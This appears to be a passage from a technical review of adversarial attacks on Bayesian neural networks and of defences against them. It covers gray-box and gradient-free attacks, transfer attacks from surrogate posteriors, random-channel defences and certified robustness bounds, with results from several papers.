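In the matching distribution attack, the target had twice the mean and twice the standard deviation of the original posterior predictive distribution. Only the attacker with the worst measurements did much worse than the white-box attacker, ending with a KL divergence of 19.63. At small budgets, the attacker with the best seven measurements beat the white-box attacker. The white-box attacker could have made the same changes, so it had not found the best input. Noisy gradients are a likely reason, since Algorithm 2 also seemed to stop early on the linear wine model.

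### An uncertainty attack that failed

Arce and colleagues also ran a gray-box test on their simulated regression with two inputs. The attacker fitted the right kind of model, but to a different dataset from the same source and with a narrower prior. When the goal was to move the mean, this attacker did about as well as a white-box attacker up to a budget of about 0.3, and clearly worse above that. It found no successful attack at any budget when the goal was to quadruple the variance while keeping the mean fixed.

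For the mean, the white-box attack reaches its target at a budget of about 0.3. Below that, both attackers use the whole budget and move the input in nearly the same direction, because both datasets give similar coefficients. Above it, the gray-box attacker stops at an input where the substitute model predicts the target, but the defender's model predicts a slightly different value there.

Two differences between the simulated test and the winery example help explain the failure on variance. The winery's distribution attack can make most of its progress by moving the mean, which transfers well between models, while in the simulated test shifting the mean only hurts the attack. The simulated attacker also had none of the defender's training data, whereas the winery attackers used that data, a third of which is probably more than a thousand wines.

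An attack on variance in this model has little effect unless the training set is very small, and models trained on different small datasets can differ a lot. When the attacker's substitute and the defender's model are each trained on ten points, their coefficients typically differ by about 0.4 in any given direction. To keep the mean fixed, the attacker moves along a line where the substitute's prediction is constant, but the defender's mean shifts by about 0.4 per unit of distance along that line.

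For a short move of length $d$ from the origin, the larger variance lowers the KL divergence by about $0.14 d^2$, while the shift in the mean raises it by about $0.08 d^2$ on average. For roughly one pair of datasets in five, the increase exceeds the decrease, and the attacker would do better to change nothing. A single unlucky dataset could therefore produce the reported failure.

Arce and colleagues take the result as a sign that secrecy can protect a model. That is plausible for the uncertainty of a model fitted to little data, but hiding the architecture barely protected the mean in the winery results. Secrecy should also help less when the inputs are strongly correlated, because every dataset from the same source then covers the same input directions poorly.

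### Learning from outputs alone

Some attackers can only submit inputs and read the predictions. They can estimate a gradient by *finite differences*, nudging one input at a time by a small amount $h$ in each direction:

$$\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial x_j} \approx \frac{\mu(x + h e_j) - \mu(x - h e_j)}{2h},$$

where $e_j$ changes input $j$ alone. For an MNIST image, one gradient takes 1,568 queries and 40 steps take about 63,000.

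Using fresh posterior draws for every prediction does little to stop an attacker who has the posterior, but it seriously hinders one who must estimate slopes from the system's answers. Suppose the system averages 100 new draws whose class probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2. Each answer then has a standard deviation of 0.02, and with a step of $h = 0.01$ the estimated slope for one pixel has a standard deviation of 1.4. The typical slope in the variational BNN that Däubener and Fischer attacked was about 0.019 per pixel, 75 times smaller. Increasing the step to $h = 0.1$ cuts the noise tenfold but follows the local slope less closely. A system that reuses stored draws adds no such noise.

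In regression, an attacker who sees only one random outcome per query can use the same method. In the earlier example with a slope of 2 and a noise level of 1, the slope estimate from two queries 0.2 apart has a standard deviation of 7.1. The estimate from a single score-function draw, which requires the model's likelihood, has a standard deviation of 6.6.

Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2020), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared three attacks that use only a BNN's averaged predictions. One feeds finite-difference gradients into FGSM or PGD. Another trains an ordinary network to imitate the BNN's predictions and attacks that network. The third is a genetic algorithm. It starts from random changes within the budget, scores each by the loss it causes, combines the better ones, adds random mutations and repeats.

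They attacked posteriors from five inference methods, using 500 test images from each dataset. On MNIST, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1, the genetic algorithm was the strongest attack against every method. It succeeded on up to 40% of the images on which gradient attacks had failed. Under PGD, accuracy stayed at about 95% for HMC networks but fell to about 10% for networks sampled with SWAG, which fits a normal distribution around the path of ordinary training. On Fashion-MNIST, with a budget of 0.05, the genetic algorithm was still the strongest attack against HMC, but PGD was strongest against the other four methods.

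PGD's weakness against HMC may have causes other than gradients cancelling across the posterior, the theory that Yuan and colleagues take it to support. Their PGD took only five steps, and a gradient-free attack beating a gradient attack is also a classic sign of faulty gradients. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, measured the gradients of individual HMC and VI networks on MNIST and found that between 61% and 87% had vanished before any averaging. Cancellation between draws cannot explain gradients that vanish within a single network, but such gradients can round to zero when the network is very confident.

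Rounding would also explain how the other attacks ranked against HMC. Finite differences compare two nearly identical inputs, so they fail where the gradient rounds to zero, and they did no better than PGD. The genetic algorithm and the imitation network both did better. The genetic algorithm compares inputs much further apart, and the imitation network has its own gradients.

### Surrogate posteriors

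An attacker with no access to the target's outputs has to attack a substitute and rely on *transfer*, the tendency of an input that fools one network to fool others. Gubri and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the target's training data, architecture and weight decay, but not its weights. They argue that these weights, which depend on a random starting point and random batches of data, behave roughly like one draw from the posterior. The attacker should therefore look for a change to the input that, on average, fools networks drawn from the posterior.

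A cyclical version of SGLD samples the networks. Each cycle begins with a high learning rate, which moves the network to a new peak of the posterior, and then collects several draws at a lower rate with added noise. An iterative attack uses one draw per architecture at each step and rotates through the rest, so extra draws do not slow the attack.

On ImageNet, with the architecture known, these draws transferred as well as four to six separately trained networks and took about a third of the training computation. For unknown architectures, Gubri and colleagues derive an average over architectures, weighted by how well each explains the training data. These weights differ from the probabilities that the defender chose each architecture, though the experiments weighted all architectures equally. They attacked four architectures at a time and tested the altered images on a fifth. The table gives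 the percentage of altered ImageNet images that fooled the target, under an $L_\infty$ limit.

| Target | One trained network per architecture | Posterior draws per architecture |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69.7 | 92.2 |
| ResNeXt50 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
| DenseNet121 | 61.0 | 90.9 |
| MNASNet | 82.3 | 95.9 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 49.7 | 79.4 |

Both columns use the same amount of training. On CIFAR-10, four separately trained networks per architecture, with four times the training, outperformed the posterior draws on all five targets under an $L_\infty$ limit. So posterior sampling produces a diverse set of substitutes with less training, but separate training can also produce one. Under an $L_2$ limit the posterior draws did better, partly because the separately trained networks' gradients often vanished.

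Gubri and colleagues tested only ordinary networks as targets. The approach should work even better against a BNN that averages many draws, since the BNN's prediction is close to the average that the attacker already targets.

### Protecting influential inputs

The simplest defence is to stop the attacker from changing the inputs that matter most. In linear regression, an $L_2$ attack of size $\epsilon$ can shift the mean by at most $\epsilon$ times the length of the coefficient vector, and protecting an input removes its coefficient from that vector. With coefficients of $(-1, 2)$, protecting the second input lowers the maximum shift from $2.24\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. Raising the prediction by 3.5 would then take an input change of size 3.5 instead of 1.57.

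The winery attack that used only the seven weakest measurements gives a rough idea of how much protecting the four strongest would help a neural network. The error of 1.36 probably overstates the benefit, because that attacker's substitute model also lacked the four strongest measurements. A white-box attacker would know them and could still use them to compute the gradient.

Arce and colleagues also suggest reducing the correlation between inputs. Merging two inputs that nearly always move together removes the poorly covered direction that an uncertainty attack would use. They regard all of these measures as partial solutions.

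### The attacker as a random channel

*Adversarial training*, the best-known defence for ordinary networks, fits the model to attacked versions of its training inputs. This assumes a particular attack, usually the worst that can be found. In their framework paper, Arce and colleagues instead describe the attacker with a *channel*, a probability distribution $p(x' \mid x, \theta)$ over the altered inputs that could result from a clean input $x$. The channel can be Gaussian noise, a gradient attack with noise added, a mixture of several attacks, or the output of a second network trained to generate attacks.

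Ye and Zhu's earlier Bayesian defence (2018) alternates between sampling the model's parameters and sampling an attacked dataset. A higher loss makes the parameters less probable and the attacked dataset more probable. Arce and colleagues prove that no joint distribution can have both of these conditional distributions, so the samples do not come from a valid posterior. Their framework starts from a joint model and derives two defences from it.

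The *prediction-time* defence trains the model as usual. When an input $x'$ arrives, the defence infers a distribution over the clean inputs that could have produced it and averages the model's predictions over that distribution. For example, suppose clean inputs are one-dimensional and standard normal, and the channel adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the observed value is 2, the defence averages predictions over a normal distribution with mean 1.6 and variance 0.2.

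For images, this requires a probability model of all clean images. Arce and colleagues use the training images $x_i$ as a stand-in:

$$p(y \mid x', \mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_s \frac{\sum_i c_{si}\, p(y \mid x_i, \theta^{(s)})}{\sum_i c_{si}}, \qquad c_{si} = p(x' \mid x_i, \theta^{(s)}) .$$

In the fixed version, the networks classify training images rather than $x'$ itself, and each image counts in proportion to the probability that the channel would turn it into $x'$. An adaptive version also gives more weight to the posterior draws that best explain $x'$.

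Prediction becomes slow because the system has to evaluate the channel for every pair of posterior draw and training image. With only five draws and 100 randomly chosen training images, the adaptive version took 2,470 milliseconds per MNIST image, compared with 1.6 milliseconds for ordinary prediction. Using all 60,000 training images would take about 25 minutes per image if the time grew in proportion. On the small regression datasets, prediction took only about five times as long as usual. The system also has to keep the training data in memory, and for many realistic attacks nobody can compute the channel's density.

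The *training-time* defence moves this work into the fitting of the model. It assumes that each training label belongs to a hidden, attacked version of its input, so the likelihood becomes an average over the channel:

$$p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta) = \int p(y_i \mid x', \theta)\, p(x' \mid x_i, \theta)\, dx' .$$

The resulting posterior gives more weight to parameter settings that predict well on attacked inputs. Prediction is as fast as for any other BNN, and the defence does not need a model of clean images.

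Fitting it by VI requires the logarithm of this average, which leads to the same biased ratio as in a distribution attack. Arce and colleagues avoid the ratio by averaging the log-probabilities instead, which gives a lower bound on their objective. This bound penalises a single bad outcome more heavily than the original objective does, which is reasonable for a defence.

### How well the random channel works

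Arce and colleagues tested both defences on variational BNNs. The table shows their results on MNIST with an $L_2$ budget of 2, with accuracy in percent and log loss averaged over the test images. PGD+ here means PGD followed by the entropy attack.

| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, PGD | Accuracy, PGD+ | Accuracy, entropy attack | Log loss, PGD | Log loss, entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
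| None | 96 | 6 | 53 | 89 | 16.33 | 0.41 |
| Adversarial training | 87 | 14 | 60 | 79 | 14.90 | 3.24 |
| Training-time, one-step attack with noise | 96 | 67 | 84 | 93 | 3.56 | 0.81 |
| Training-time, mixture of attacks | 97 | 70 | 87 | 94 | 2.88 | 0.43 |
| Training-time, learned attacker | 96 | 60 | 83 | 93 | 4.64 | 0.81 |
| Prediction-time, fixed | 87 | 77 | 85 | 86 | 10.71 | 9.69 |
| Prediction-time, adaptive | 89 | 81 | 84 | 88 | 4.10 | 3.38 |

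The training-time defences preserve accuracy on clean images and raise accuracy under PGD from 6% to 60–70%. This depends on training with equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Training only on images attacked by the learned attacker reduced accuracy on clean images to 59%. The model trained against the mixture performs best, although its training attacks took only one step with a budget of 1.

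The comparison with adversarial training is less convincing. That baseline also trained on one-step attacks, whereas adversarial training usually uses many-step PGD, so the baseline's 14% is easy to beat.

The defences mainly reduce the number of wrong labels, and the log losses are less encouraging than the accuracies. Under PGD, all the defended models have log losses above 2.30, the value for a model that gives every digit a probability of one tenth, so they still make very confident mistakes. Against the entropy attack, no defence improves on the undefended model's log loss of 0.41, and only the mixture comes close.

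Log loss also shows a problem with the prediction-time defence. Even without an attack, the adaptive version has a log loss of 3.46 at 89% accuracy, so its mistakes must have an average log loss of about 31, which corresponds to a probability near $10^{-14}$ for the true digit. Nearly all the weight probably falls on a single training image, because channel probabilities over 784 pixels differ by very large factors. Arce and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to oversmoothing, but that would make the predictions cautious.

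The high accuracy of the prediction-time defence under PGD also needs a stronger test. The channel densities $c_{si}$ depend on $x'$, so a proper attack has to differentiate them too. The paper does not state whether its attacks did this or targeted only the network inside the defence.

Arce and colleagues simulated a filter by mixing images of digits and clothing, attacking both, and keeping the half of the predictions with the lowest entropy. The mixture and learned-attacker models had the highest accuracy on the retained images at every attack budget. This is the best evidence that the training-time defence also protects uncertainty estimates.

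Regression results vary between datasets. With a budget of 2, PGD raised the undefended wine model's error from 0.75 to 15.2, while the error of the model trained against a learned attacker rose from 0.79 to 0.90. Always predicting the average score would give an error of about 0.9, so the defended model's predictions are hard to move partly because they carry little information about individual wines. On the energy data, PGD raised the mixture model's error only from 2.27 to 2.93, compared with 2.32 to 8.55 without a defence. On the housing data, the same defence had a slightly higher error under PGD than no defence (0.52 against 0.43), though it did better under PGD+.

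### Certified bounds

A defence that survives every known attack may still fail against a better one. A *certificate* rules this out by proving that no input within the budget can succeed. *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two properties that researchers certify for BNNs. *Probabilistic robustness* is the posterior probability of drawing a network that no allowed change can fool. *Decision robustness* concerns the decision based on the averaged prediction.

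Probabilistic robustness and the robustness of the averaged prediction can differ completely. In the earlier example of cancelling gradients, a move of 0.4 in the right direction fools either network alone, so the probabilistic robustness at that budget is zero, yet the averaged prediction keeps its class. However, a strong enough result for individual networks protects the average. If 80% of the posterior's networks give the true class a probability of at least 0.7 everywhere in the ball, the averaged probability is at least 0.56.

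To bound probabilistic robustness, a verifier chooses a box in parameter space, which sets a range for each weight, and computes the range of outputs that any weights in the box could produce from any allowed input. If all those outputs are safe, the box's posterior probability counts towards the certificate. This is hard for large networks. With independent normal weights, a box that extends two standard deviations either side of the mean holds 95% of the probability for one weight, but only about 1% for 100 weights. To hold 90% for 10,000 weights, the box must extend 4.4 standard deviations either side, and a box that wide is likely to include weights that produce unsafe outputs.

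Exact solvers for ordinary networks do not carry over to Bayesian ones, because the weights are also unknowns and the equations multiply them together from layer to layer. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, search for boxes of safe weights by expanding them step by step, guided by the network's gradient. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, their bounds were up to 40% tighter than the best earlier ones.

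Zhang and colleagues use sampling instead. They draw random inputs and networks and enclose the outputs in a simple shape. For ten outputs and a shape with 20 sides, about 5,800 samples are enough to guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, that at most 1% of random outputs fall outside it. This guarantee covers inputs drawn at random, but an attacker would search for the remaining 1%.

They also bound the average score over the worst cases, such as the worst quarter. For ten class probabilities and a million samples, their general formula gives a margin of error above 50. The score lies between $-1$ and 1, so the formula guarantees nothing at that sample size. Applying the bound directly to the one-dimensional score would avoid most of this problem.

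*Randomised smoothing* scales much better, because it needs only sampled predictions. The system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times and combines the answers. For a BNN, each noisy copy can also get its own posterior draw. If a noisy prediction falls in some set of outcomes with probability $p$ at the original input, then at any input within an $L_2$ distance $r$ the probability is at least

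$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A majority vote therefore cannot change within a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, covering the budget of 0.5 that Arce and colleagues used against digits requires about 98% of the noisy copies to get the right answer. Establishing this with 99.9% confidence takes at least 342 samples per image, all of them correct. The certificate applies to the vote, and the BNN without the noise may still be easy to fool.

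Smoothing causes a different problem in regression. If a car might turn before or after another vehicle passes, averaging the two predicted paths gives a third path that the driver would not take. In *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) sort the noisy predictions into clusters, discard outliers, average within each cluster and keep the clusters as separate possibilities. They prove a lower bound on the probability that the result stays within chosen regions for every input in the ball.

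On data from a driving simulator, the predicted distributions were 27% closer to the true ones than those from the earlier smoothing method. In a simulated drone controller, Figueiredo and colleagues reduced collisions by 90% compared with the best existing smoothing method.
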